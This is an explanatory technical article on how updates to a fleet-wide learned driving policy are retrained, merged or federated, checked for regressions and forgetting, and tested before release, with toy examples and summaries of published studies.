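# How updates to a shared driving policy are validated before they reach every vehicle

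## What a shared driving policy is and what an update changes

A driving policy is a learned model that turns what a vehicle senses into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking commands. Companies that run self-driving taxis, and carmakers that sell driver assistance, commonly put one such policy on every vehicle of a given type. They gather recordings from the road, retrain the policy on them, and send the new version to all the vehicles. This is called fleet learning, because many vehicles supply the data or model updates that improve one shared policy. After retraining the policy and before sending it out, engineers validate it by checking whether the new version drives at least as well as the old one, including in situations unrelated to the reason for the retraining.

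A policy can be written as a function a = π_θ(o), where the input o is the sensor data, the output a is the path or command, and θ is the weights, a very long list of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights until the outputs on the training examples score well. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while the car drives, so an update to the policy replaces the old list of numbers with a new one.

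### How the system is built, and who is watching it

Developers can divide the driving task among several models or give all of it to one. The industry relied on specialised modules early on, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. One model detected pedestrians, another tracked cars, and another recognised when a light turned green. A pure end-to-end system uses a single network to turn camera pixels into steering commands. Both kinds of system contain a driving policy, because both output a path or a command.

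The difference between modular and end-to-end systems affects how an update can be checked. In a modular system, an engineer can retrain the pedestrian detector alone and score it on labelled pictures. But the planner then receives different inputs, such as a pedestrian reported a third of a second sooner, and may brake differently although nobody changed it. An end-to-end network has no such intermediate output to inspect. Waymo describes its own system as between the two, with a few large models and a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo considers pure end-to-end designs too opaque to trust, though it also competes with companies that build them. Its checking layer uses AI too, so it is hard to review for the same reasons as other learned models.

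Who catches a mistake depends on whether a person is supervising the car. In supervised driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a person behind the wheel watches the road and takes over when the system errs, whereas in driverless operation nobody in the car has that job. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives release guidelines, drawn from Waymo's practice, for driverless operation, which is "Level 4" on the industry's scale of automation. If an update makes the car drift towards the kerb, an attentive supervisor will correct much of the drift, and the only trace may be a takeover in the log. Without a supervisor, the drift continues until the software corrects it or the car hits something.

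For the same reason, a vehicle's performance with a safety driver won't necessarily predict its performance without one. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* points out that all of Tesla's robotaxis in California have safety drivers. Mileage totals don't always show whether a safety driver was present. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles in December 2026, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the figure included supervised miles.

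### Two meanings of "cloned"

Behaviour cloning is a training method that produces an imperfect copy of human driving behaviour. The developer collects recordings of people driving and adjusts the policy's weights until its output in each recorded situation is close to what the human did.

A cloned policy is one set of weights copied unchanged to every vehicle in a fleet. Copying a policy in this way is independent of behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate human drivers. A developer could train a policy by behaviour cloning and run it in a single test car, or train one by trial and error in simulation and install it in thousands. Behaviour cloning can pass on the human drivers' bad habits or fail to reproduce their good ones, whereas copying the weights gives every car the same faults, wherever they came from.

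### Why a retrained model is harder to review than changed code

Suppose a programmer adds a hand-written rule that makes the car wait longer at a stop line. A reviewer can compare the two versions of the program, see the dozen changed lines, and trace which other parts of the program use them. Conventional code can also behave unexpectedly, because of timing or a variable that two functions share, but a reviewer can look for the cause by tracing the code.

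Retraining produces no such list. A comparison of the old and new weights would typically show an enormous number of small numerical differences, and nobody can tell from those what the car will now do at a roundabout. Retraining the policy to handle one situation can also change how it responds to others, because the same weights affect its response to many situations.

An invented toy model can show the effect. Suppose a policy brakes whenever a score exceeds 1.0. The score is a weighted sum of how strongly the sensors detect a pale, low shape and how strongly they detect movement across the lane. The old weights are 0.8 and 0.6, respectively. Drivers complain that the car brakes for plastic bags, so the developer trains the policy on a scene with a bag until the car drives on.

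| Scene (shape, movement) | Old weights (0.8, 0.6) | Trained on the bag only (0.68, 0.54) | Trained on both scenes (0.6, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag (1.0, 0.5) | 1.10, brakes | 0.95, drives on | 0.95, drives on |
| Crouching pedestrian in a pale coat (0.7, 0.9) | 1.10, brakes | 0.96, drives on | 1.05, brakes |

Training only on the bag scene corrected the policy's response to the bag but made its response to the pedestrian wrong, which nobody intended. The last column shows that some weights handle both scenes, but training on the bag alone did not favor them over weights that handle only the bag.

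The same thing holds in general, to a first approximation. If one small training step lowers the score f for a scene x, the score for some other scene x′ changes by about

−η · ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where η is the size of the step and each ∇f lists how sensitive the score is to each weight in that scene. The product of the two lists measures how far the scenes depend on the same weights. In the toy case it is 1.0 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.15, and a step of 0.12 takes 0.138 off the pedestrian's score. Only where the product is zero does the second scene escape. A real network goes through a great many such steps, with lists far too long for anyone to work out the consequences by hand.

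Mixing the old training data back in protects the situations those data contain, as in the last column, but it protects other situations less reliably. Even retraining from scratch on identical data, with a different random starting point, can produce a model that behaves differently in situations where the data don't determine what it should do. Developers therefore have to test for side effects. When the robotaxi developer Motional retrains its models to handle pedestrians who step out from between parked cars, the models must improve on both a dedicated pedestrian dataset and the overall dataset before they go back to the vehicles, according to Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021). The overall dataset is there to catch damage in other situations, though the overall score can still rise while particular cases get worse.

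### The two versions and the two kinds of test

The current version is the approved policy running in the fleet. The candidate is the new version being tested as its possible replacement. A candidate includes more than the weights. Favarò and colleagues define a candidate configuration as specified hardware and software, integrated into a particular vehicle platform for a particular use. By that definition, the same weights on a different vehicle platform make a different candidate.

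A regression is something that the current version does correctly and the candidate does worse, such as handling the pedestrian in the toy model. A candidate may outperform human drivers on average and still have regressions, so developers also need to compare it with the current version. Favarò and colleagues' criterion on predicted collisions compares a release with both a human benchmark and previous releases.

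Engineers compare the two versions by running both through the same situations, in either open-loop or closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded sensor data, and its output has no effect on what happens next. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change the scene it then has to deal with.

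Suppose a candidate steers half a degree to the left of the recorded path on a straight road at 55 miles an hour. An open-loop test registers a half-degree error in every frame, but each new frame comes from the recording and still shows the car in the middle of the lane. On a real road, the same error would carry the car sideways by about eight inches a second and over the line of an ordinary American lane in roughly four seconds, unless the policy steered back as the line came closer. The open-loop test cannot show whether it would. Open-loop tests are still useful because they need few resources, use real sensor data, and quickly reveal where two versions differ. Closed-loop tests show what those differences lead to, but in simulation their value depends on how realistically the simulated road users react.

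### What copying does to a rare fault

A hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, covers 600,000 miles a day, or 4.2 million a week. In this example, the cars' shared policy has a fault that appears, on average, once in 100,000 miles.

One car takes 500 days to drive that far, so its owner could easily go a year without meeting the fault and honestly believe the car has none. Across the fleet, the fault appears about six times a day. An engineer who tested the candidate in a single car for a week, or 1,400 miles, would have a 1.4 per cent chance of seeing it, but it would appear about 42 times in the first week after a release to every car. Even a fault that appears once in ten million miles, a distance one car would need about 137 years to drive, would appear in this fleet about every seventeen days.

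These are averages, and failures caused by a shared fault may cluster in time. If a first snowfall or an unusual arrangement of cones triggers the fault, every car that encounters it may respond in the same wrong way. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the company's recall documents, that Waymo's robotaxis had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9 alone.

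The invented fleet is about the size of a real one. In June 2026 the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2026), acknowledged a recall of 3,871 of Waymo's fifth-generation driving systems. By November, Rivers had counted 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo says only that its fleet drives "millions of road miles" a week. Its published safety data, as relayed by El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), show 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, growing by around 50 million a quarter. That growth is about 3.8 million miles a week, which is probably an undercount for the whole fleet because the data cover five cities. At that pace, a fault that occurs once every 100,000 miles would appear about 38 times a week.

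Sharing a policy multiplies the effect of corrections as well as faults. If 3,000 human drivers share a bad habit, someone has to persuade each of them separately, whereas a correction to a cloned policy reaches every car that takes the update. In the invented fleet, a complete cure for the fault would prevent about 2,200 occurrences a year. A recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA in December 2025 shows both effects. It covered 3,067 driving systems and reported that 100 per cent of them had the defect. The affected software began with the release of August 20, 2025 and ended before the release of November 5, eleven weeks later.

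A correction that doesn't work reaches every vehicle too. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses.

### The steps from recording to release

Developers arrange the work in different ways and often go back a step when a test fails. An update generally passes through this sequence:

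1. Engineers pick out useful cases from the fleet's recordings and label them.
2. They retrain the policy, which yields a candidate.
3. They choose the tests that the candidate has to pass, including situations that the current version already handles.
4. They run both versions through those tests, largely in simulation, and compare the results case by case.
5. They try the candidate in real vehicles: in shadow mode (it runs on live sensor data but does not control the car), on test tracks, and on public roads with supervising drivers.
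6. They work out whether the evidence is sufficient, and reviewers judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after testing and safety measures.
7. If the reviewers approve, the developer begins a staged rollout, releasing the update to a small part of the fleet first and widening it while staff watch the results.
8. If harm appears, the developer limits where the cars may drive, issues a correction, or carries out a rollback, which returns the vehicles to an earlier approved version.

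## Turning many vehicles' experience into one candidate model

A candidate model starts from recordings of driving, most of which are of little use for training. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on a 2025 conference talk by Tesla's vice-president Ashok Elluswamy, puts the fleet's output at 500 years of driving a day, or about 4.4 million hours, most of it "boring". In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple end-to-end model on datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours to find out how much extra data a given improvement requires. If the claim about Tesla's fleet is right, its cars collect as much as the largest of those datasets in under three minutes. Developers therefore have plenty of driving data but too little that is useful, and Waymo names finding the most valuable data as a key challenge in its machine learning.

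Almost everything public about how these companies select and use their data comes from the companies themselves. The pipeline descriptions below are company claims and leave out too much for an outsider to repeat the work.

### Which moments a vehicle keeps

A Tesla has seven cameras, each taking 36 five-megapixel frames a second, according to the notes on Elluswamy's talk. That makes about 1.26 billion pixels a second before compression, far more than a car could send over its owner's internet connection. Tesla therefore relies on triggers, which are rules that save a short clip when some condition holds, such as hard braking, a takeover by the driver, or a large gap between the path the policy planned and the path the driver took. Elluswamy said automated pipelines then pick out the most valuable samples, according to Teslarati, a news site that follows the company. The number that reaches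 training can be modest. *Tesla's New Full Self-Driving Update Has Loads Of Potential Improvements* (Loveday, 2022) reports that Tesla's release notes for a May 2022 version mentioned some 250,000 fleet clips.

Suppose the fault from the earlier example appears about six times a day across the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, and engineers write a trigger that catches five of the six events. If the trigger also misfires once every 50 miles, the cars upload 12,000 clips of ordinary driving a day along with the five useful ones. A stricter trigger that misfires once every 5,000 miles reduces the number of ordinary clips to 120. But it may catch only two of the six events, and the cars soon overwrite their recordings of the other four.

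Triggers also skew the collection. A takeover trigger records only the mistakes that a supervising driver notices, so it misses a car entering a closed lane if the driver doesn't intervene. Waymo, whose robotaxis have no driver to take over, uses an AI model called the Critic to search driving logs for poor behaviour, and adds feedback from riders and communities. Motional's engineers search stored logs with database queries, for example to find nearby jaywalking pedestrians whose movements the system predicted badly. They can run a new query on any old recording that was transferred from the car, whereas a new trigger captures only events that happen after they install it.

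### Labelling and balancing

Motional's labelling method depends on the kind of mistake. If its system failed to detect a pedestrian, human annotators label the scene. If the system detected the pedestrian but predicted her movements badly, a high-quality perception system in the cloud produces the training data automatically. Prediction mistakes are easier to label automatically because the recording shows what the pedestrian did next. Nothing in the recording marks a pedestrian the system missed, and an automatic labeller might miss her too.

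For a driving policy, the label is often the path that the car should have taken. A recording shows that path when a person drove well, but not when the car drove itself badly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports far more driverless miles than manually driven ones. A candidate that simply copied the car's own driving would learn its predecessor's mistakes. For the events that the Critic flags, Waymo generates better alternatives and trains on those. It also trains the policy in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards and penalties.

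Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving model would risk evaluating its own driving. Yet the driving model, the Critic and the simulator all derive from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model fails to recognise an unusual object, the driving model may mishandle it and the Critic may miss the error for the same reason. Complaints from riders and the public don't have this weakness, but they cover only what people notice and report.

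Engineers also have to decide how often each kind of scene appears in training. Motional points out that more examples of ordinary saloon cars eventually add little to a detector, while a single racing tricycle may add a lot. Engineers usually show the model rare cases more often than they occur, but this also makes the model overestimate how likely they are. Suppose, in an invented example, that a pedestrian steps out in 10 of 1,000 recordings of a car passing a parked van. If engineers include each of those 10 recordings ten times, the training set has 100 such cases in 1,090, and a model trained on it will put the chance of a pedestrian stepping out at about 9 per cent instead of 1. It will probably brake for parked vans more readily. That may be worthwhile, but the engineers should be aware that it results from their choice of training mix. They can restore the true odds by giving each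 copy a tenth of the weight in training, but this also removes most of the added emphasis on the rare cases.

### Retraining, and keeping the test data out

Once the data is ready, engineers either continue training the current version, which is called fine-tuning, or restart from an earlier point. Waymo's main models are too big to run on a vehicle, so the company then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large "teachers" do. The student is the candidate, and it needs its own tests even if the teacher has been tested, because a small model may match a large one in ordinary scenes but not in some rare ones.

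If test scenes also appear in training, the candidate can pass by having memorized them. Dividing the clips at random doesn't prevent this, because two clips from one drive may show the same junction and the same pedestrian a second apart. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for updating planners (the models that choose a vehicle's path) already in service, divides its data by whole driving logs. Its 413,939 training samples come from 2,142 logs, and its 5,120 evaluation samples come from 448 others. Splitting by log isn't enough for a fleet, because many cars pass the same roadworks on the same day. One workable rule is to assign all clips from a given place and week to either training or testing before anyone labels them.

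Setting clips aside for testing leaves fewer for training. The better trigger in the invented fleet yields about 35 clips of the fault in its first week. If engineers train on all 35, they have none left to test whether the candidate handles examples it hasn't seen, but setting ten aside removes more than a quarter of the training clips.

Test data can also leak without entering the training set. Engineers who build twenty candidates and keep the one with the best test score have fitted their choice to the test data. An automatic labeller trained on the test scenes can carry information about those scenes into the training labels. Li and colleagues forbid users of their benchmark from using the evaluation data to choose settings or versions, but acknowledge that those data informed the benchmark's design.

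### Pooling the recordings

The simplest way to combine many vehicles' experience is to put the selected clips into one dataset and train one model on it centrally. Tesla, Waymo and Motional all describe some form of this. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the average error over all the clips, which can produce driving unlike that of any driver in the data.

Suppose half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left, written −1, and half on the right, written +1. A model that must output a single number a, and that training penalises by the squared error, has the average error

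½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The average error is smallest at a = 0, where the car drives straight into the obstacle. The error there is 1, compared with 2 for passing properly on either side. More data of the same kind would not change this, and an open-loop test that uses the same error would also give the crash the better score.

A model can avoid the problem by representing several possible paths and choosing one. Diffusion Planner, one of the two planners that Li and colleagues tested, generates a path by sampling, so it can in principle go left one time and right another without ever going down the middle. The developer then has to check that every path the model might sample is acceptable, which takes more runs per scenario.

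### Federated averaging

Sometimes the recordings can't travel. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training*, which the chipmaker published in October 2024, cites data-protection laws in China, the European Union and Korea, as well as the cost of moving sensor data in bulk. Federated learning leaves the recordings where they are and moves the weights. Its standard form is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. A server sends the current weights to each vehicle or site, each site trains a copy on its own data, and the server combines the results:

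w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is the set of weights returned by site k, n_k is the number of training examples at that site, and n is the total number of examples. The server then sends out the new weights, and the next round begins.

If every site takes one small training step per round, this gives exactly the same result as one step on the pooled data:

Σ_k (n_k / n) · (w − η∇F_k(w)) = w − η∇F(w)

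where F_k is the average error at site k, F is the average error over all the data, and η is the step size, as before. In practice, sites take many steps per round to save communication. Each copy then moves towards what suits its own roads, and the average of the copies may not suit any of them.

The weighting favours regions with more data. Suppose region A supplies 90 per cent of the examples and the best value of some parameter there is 1, while region B supplies the rest and needs −1. The weighted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The squared error is 0.04 in A and 3.24 in B, but the overall figure is only 0.36, so a developer who looks at the total alone could miss how badly B fares. Pooling the recordings would give the same result, because 0.9(w − 1)² + 0.1(w + 1)² is also smallest at w = 0.8. Equal weights for the two regions give 0, which is wrong for both, so the model needs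 some way to behave differently in each.

In *FedE2E*, Lian and López (2026) tested how well federated methods work for closed-loop driving. They used data from four towns in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 72,459 to 125,655 samples per town. The model turns camera images, speed and a navigation command into steering and acceleration. They ran each resulting model on 220 routes and gave it a driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

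| Training method | Driving score after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on a single town | 50.01 | – |
| Federated averaging | 7.05 | 58.54 |
| FedE2E | 55.85 | 60.35 |
| Central training on all four towns | 63.30 | – |

(The two models without federated rounds appear in the first column of scores for comparison.)

One round of averaging produced a model that completed 8 per cent of its routes on average, far worse than any of the four models that went into it. Five rounds recovered most of the lost performance. In the first round of Lian and López's own method, FedE2E, the server trains a new student model instead of averaging the weights. It keeps one town's data and uses the models from the other three towns as teachers. It readjusts the teachers' internal statistics to its own data, aligns their internal features with the student's, and trains the student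 to match both a blend of the teachers and the recorded driving.

Central training still performed better, but it completed only 29 per cent of the routes successfully, so the comparison is between weak driving models in a simulator. After five rounds, FedE2E led federated averaging by less than two points, but federated averaging's score varied by 1.4 points between repeated training runs.

NVIDIA says its cross-border system had been in production for over a year when the post appeared, with about 30 data scientists using it and a dozen models released. The system connects two training systems in different places, rather than individual cars, through a server in Japan. To avoid conflicting updates, the sites take turns training one model (round-robin) instead of averaging their weights. In the example with regions A and B, this pulls the parameter towards 1 and then towards −1, and the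 final value depends on which region trained last and for how long. NVIDIA reports that most of the released models match or beat locally trained ones. A comparison with a model trained on pooled data would be more informative, but the laws that motivated the system make this hard to run. Most of the models NVIDIA names recognise signs, obstacles or the state of other vehicles, and one identifies the path that the car takes.

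### Merging separately tuned models

Model merging combines the weights of finished models, usually without further training. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) proposed it for robot fleets, so that robots could share skills by sending trained weights instead of data. In the simplest version, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls uniform weight averaging, each weight of the new model is the plain mean of the corresponding weights in the old ones. A more flexible version starts from the common ancestor θ₀ and adds a share of each model's changes:

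θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ_k λ_k (θ_k − θ₀)

*ACLArena* (2026) explains that directly averaging models fine-tuned from the same starting point is meaningful because they stay in a connected region of the space of possible weights. Two networks trained from different random starts may have the same skills in different units. If unit 5 responds to pedestrians in one network and to traffic lights in the other, averaging produces a unit that responds weakly to both.

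Even models with a common architecture and similar training data don't always merge well. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMerge*, trained one copy of the driving model Interfuser on CARLA city scenes and another on countryside scenes. They then merged the two in several ways and measured driving scores in closed loop.

| Model | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on city scenes | 79.60 | 28.43 |
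| Trained on countryside scenes | 25.39 | 42.07 |
| Plain average of the two | 37.45 | 59.87 |
| AutoMerge | 89.51 | 47.83 |
| City model fine-tuned on countryside scenes | 89.25 | 48.78 |

Plain averaging cut the city model's score by more than half. Lu and colleagues attribute such losses partly to sign conflicts. If a weight has a similar size but opposite signs in the two models, the average is close to zero and what both models learned is lost. Some merging techniques remove small changes and keep only one sign where the models conflict, but removing those changes damaged the image-processing layers, which depend on dense connections. AutoMerge splits the network into blocks and searches for the best technique and settings for each block, testing each attempt on validation data from both regions. The search took 6.3 hours, compared with 10.6 for fine-tuning.

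These numbers need some caution. The table gives AutoMerge an infraction factor of 1.09 in the city, although under CARLA's usual scoring a drive with no infractions gets 1 and every infraction lowers it. Fine-tuning the city model on countryside scenes also raised its city score by almost ten points, which is odd because the usual danger is that the score would fall. The experiment gives good reason not to average driving models blindly, but much weaker evidence that a search over merging techniques can replace retraining.

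### Regional add-on modules

A developer can also keep the shared model's weights fixed and train an adapter, a set of small extra layers inside the network, for each region. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adapters made up less than 2 per cent of the planner's weights. With separate adapters for regions A and B, the troublesome parameter can be 1 in A and −1 in B, and retraining B's adapter can't change how cars drive in A.

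Add-ons can be trained for difficult situations as well as for regions. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains add-ons called adapters on hard cases and reports 41 per cent less forgetting of individual cases than retraining the whole network by reinforcement learning. The car must then select the right add-on for each situation, which introduces a new kind of fault if it chooses wrongly near a border or in an ambiguous scene. Each combination of shared model and add-on must also be tested as a separate candidate. One reason NVIDIA gives for preferring a single global model is that a separate model for each country would multiply the regulatory approvals.

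As far as operators have disclosed, they mostly pool recordings from their production fleets and retrain centrally. NVIDIA reports federated training between sites. Merged driving policies, regional adapters and federated averaging across individual cars are known mainly from research in simulators and on recorded data, though a company could be using any of them without announcing it.

### Forgetting earlier skills

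Training on the bag caused forgetting in the toy model, which no longer handled the pedestrian correctly. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has acknowledged that updates often bring regressions along with improvements, Loveday notes, though not every regression comes from forgetting.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on two published planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. They treated a trained version of each as the one in service and fine-tuned it on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group at a time. They then scored the versions in simulated 20-second scenarios, with 1 as a perfect score.

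| Version | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| In service before the updates | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| All weights retrained | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| One shared adapter retrained | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Shared adapter with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |

Retraining only a small part of the network, the adapter, didn't protect the rest of its behaviour. A regional add-on protects other regions only because cars there don't use it. Diffusion Planner did worst when only the adapter changed, because all seven groups trained the same adapter and the car couldn't switch it off.

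Replay, the most common remedy, mixes stored examples of earlier scenes into each update. Li and colleagues kept 512 samples from every finished group and minimised

L = L_new + 0.25 · L_old

so that errors on old scenes counted a quarter as much as errors on new ones. The planner had to process 19 per cent more samples, and Diffusion Planner kept its score. Studies of trajectory prediction, the related task of forecasting where other road users will go, point the same way. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2C*, report that replaying selected samples reduced forgetting by 22.71 per cent on average. *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025) found that the benefit depends on how many old samples the developer can store.

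Li and colleagues also used an eighth group of scenes, driving at high speed, only for evaluation. Even with replay, Diffusion Planner's average position error on those scenes rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of the rise came with the first update, before replay started, and may have been partly due to a change in how the researchers handled the weights. The order of the updates also affected the results. Most of Diffusion Planner's losses came from one group, labelled "stationary". Replay's lead over the plain adapter was 0.51 when that group came last but 0.01 when the order was reversed, because later updates then undid most of the damage.

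A developer who still has the old recordings can train on all groups together. This raised PlanTF's score from 0.258 to 0.480 and that of Diffusion Planner's adapter from 0.318 to 0.822. Neither beat the version already in service, and none of the 24 runs in the main experiment measurably did, although a test with 56 scenarios could easily miss small gains. On a panel of 630 scenarios, even Diffusion Planner with replay scored 0.820, against 0.851 for the version in service. These were research planners and simulated updates, so real updates may still help, but newer data alone is no reason to expect a better policy.

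Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier skills. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion* found that it limited general forgetting but left more hard cases unsolved than any other method compared. Holding the old weights in place more firmly makes it harder for the update to fix the problems that prompted it.

### Conflicting rules and bad data

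A car may turn right at a red light in most of the United States, but generally not in New York City. If the training data don't include each clip's location, they contain two different correct answers for the same red light, and the policy learns the more common one, as it did with region A's. Developers can fix this by supplying the missing information as an input, through the map, the vehicle's location or an explicit list of local rules. A model that receives a region flag r, equal to 0 in A and 1 in B, can learn w = 1 − 2r and be right in both places.

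This works only if the flag is right and the model learns to use it. The flag can be wrong when a temporary sign contradicts the map, and the model may not learn to use the flag for a region with few recordings. Giving that region's recordings more weight in training helps with the second problem. So does an onboard check against traffic law, like Waymo's, if it has the right local rules.

Data can also be corrupted. A workshop might refit a camera at a slight angle, or a new version of the labelling software might mark every cyclist half a metre too far left. Developers can look for such errors by comparing sensors with each other and checking samples of labels by hand, and they can limit the damage by capping how much any one vehicle or site contributes. In federated training the server receives weights but not recordings, so developers have to look for errors in the weights. Taking the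 median of the returned values instead of the mean can reduce the effect of a faulty site. If five sites return 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 9.0 for the same parameter, the mean is 2.6 but the median is 1.0.

But the median can't distinguish a faulty site from an unusual one, so someone has to find out why a site stands out. If nine sites send a value of 1 and a tenth, in a region with different rules, sends −1, the median is 1 and the tenth site has no influence. Lian and López face the same problem in FedE2E, which gives more influence to teachers that agree with the others. They base only half of each teacher's weight on agreement and split the other half equally among the teachers, to keep some of what the models that disagree have learned.

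Data may also be accurate but unrepresentative. A fleet that operates mostly in dry, wealthy suburbs collects data mostly from those places. Engineers can give more weight to a few snowy recordings, but if the fleet has none, they have to collect some, simulate them, or exclude snow from the operating domain.

### Recording where a candidate came from

Suppose the fleet's engineers learn in June that a batch of cameras was misaligned in March. They need to know which candidates used recordings from those cameras, and whether one of them is now on the road. They can answer only if they kept the following for every candidate:

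- the exact version from which training started, and what data that version had already seen;
- an identifier for every clip, with the vehicle, its hardware and software versions, the time and place, and the trigger or query that selected it;
- who or what labelled each clip, including the version of any automatic labeller;
- which clips were reserved for testing, and the rule that separated them;
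- how often each kind of scene appeared in training, and with what weight;
- the training code, settings, random seeds and order of the updates;
- for a federated model, each site's number of examples and the weights it returned in every round; for a merged model, the source models and the coefficients; for a student, its teacher;
- the finished weights, with a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check that a car is running that exact file.

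A category's name isn't enough to show what training data it contains. In five of Li and colleagues' seven groups, fewer than 5 per cent of the training samples were of the type the group was named after. For the "pickup-dropoff" group, training used only car-park scenes, while evaluation used mostly actual pickups and drop-offs. A developer who recorded only "trained on pickups" for such a group would have an inaccurate record. Li and colleagues disclose the mismatch and require others to report what their groups contain.

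Engineers have to keep the weights file because repeating the training may not reproduce it. Li and colleagues' results varied between full retraining runs on their hardware, even with fixed seeds. A complete record identifies the clips that went into a candidate but doesn't show which of them caused a particular behaviour. To test a suspicion about the March cameras, engineers would have to retrain without the clips from those cameras, preferably several times, and compare the results. In a federated system, they would need the site that stored the recordings to have kept them and to run this test for them.

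## Building the regression test suite and choosing what to run

Engineers run the candidate through a regression test suite, a collection of driving situations, each with a rule for deciding whether the car handled it properly. They already have the current version's results, so if the candidate fails a test that the current version passed, they know to look for a possible regression. Regressions in situations missing from the suite will go unnoticed at this stage.

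### Where the scenarios come from

The most direct source of regression tests is the system's own mistakes. When a supervising driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done without the takeover and turn any resulting collision into a test. These tests stop known faults from returning unnoticed, but they don't cover faults the fleet hasn't yet encountered.

Human crashes fill part of that gap. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) tests whether Waymo's software would have avoided reconstructed fatal collisions. Reconstruction requires detail that police reports often lack, such as how the vehicles moved in the last seconds before the crash. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) therefore also draws on dashcam footage and on studies that record ordinary people's driving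 with video and other sensors.

Traffic law is a third source of tests. Favarò and colleagues ask developers to translate each applicable rule into testable requirements. For example, "Stop for a school bus" is testable only after someone decides how far away the car must stop and when it may move again.

Engineers can also generate scenarios systematically. Kusano and colleagues list types of road user, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres, road features and traffic controls, and combine them. They discard combinations that can't produce a conflict, such as two vehicles approaching from opposite directions and both turning right. They add complications, such as low sun or a blocked view, to the rest. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, so they choose representative ones. For example, if a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it probably matters little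 whether the road has two or five lanes in that direction.

Finally, experts can list the skills a driver needs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) gives a separate verdict on each of 14 skills. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed six and failed eight. It collided in 78.8 per cent of 33 cases in which a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossed away from a crosswalk. It failed three other skills, including merging into a roundabout, with collision rates of only 2.6 to 6.7 per cent. Separate verdicts keep an average from hiding a serious weakness, and a list shows which skills have no tests.

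Waymo combined several of these sources when it prepared to expand from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix. It kept the scenarios common to both environments, dropped those for roundabouts, which the new operating domain excluded, and searched its driving data for differences between the two. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco, so engineers staged scenes in which someone suddenly leaves a crowd and walks in front of the car. They also added a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry and a scooter rider swerving out of a crosswalk.

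### One test written out in full

A usable test specifies the starting scene, how other road users behave, what counts as a pass, and a measure of how close the policy came to failing. The example below is invented, including its distances and timings. It assumes a law requiring traffic in both directions on a road without a median to stop for a school bus for as long as its red lights flash.

| Part of the test | Specification |
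|---|---|
| Starting scene | Dry two-lane road, daylight. The car is travelling at 30 mph. A school bus stands in the oncoming lane with amber lights flashing, its front 250 feet ahead of the car. |
| The bus | After 1 second, the red lights start flashing and the stop arm swings out. After 25 seconds, the lights go off and the arm folds in. |
| Other road users | At 10 seconds, a child walks out from in front of the bus and crosses the car's lane. At 16 seconds, a second child runs after her. A van follows two seconds behind the car and brakes when the car does. |
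| Pass criteria | The car stops at least 20 feet short of the bus, stays still until the red lights go off, brakes no harder than 0.4 g, touches nobody, and moves off within 10 seconds of the lights going off. |
| Margin to failure | The smaller of the margins for stopping distance and braking, as defined below. |

The test includes a second child to detect a car that moves off as soon as the first child has crossed. The braking limit protects the van, and the last pass criterion prevents a candidate from passing by never moving again.

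For a run that meets the other criteria, the margin is

m = min[(d − 20) / 20, (0.4 − b) / 0.4]

where d is the distance in feet between the stopped car and the bus, and b is the hardest braking in g. Dividing by each limit puts feet and g on a common scale, although engineers could reasonably choose another scale.

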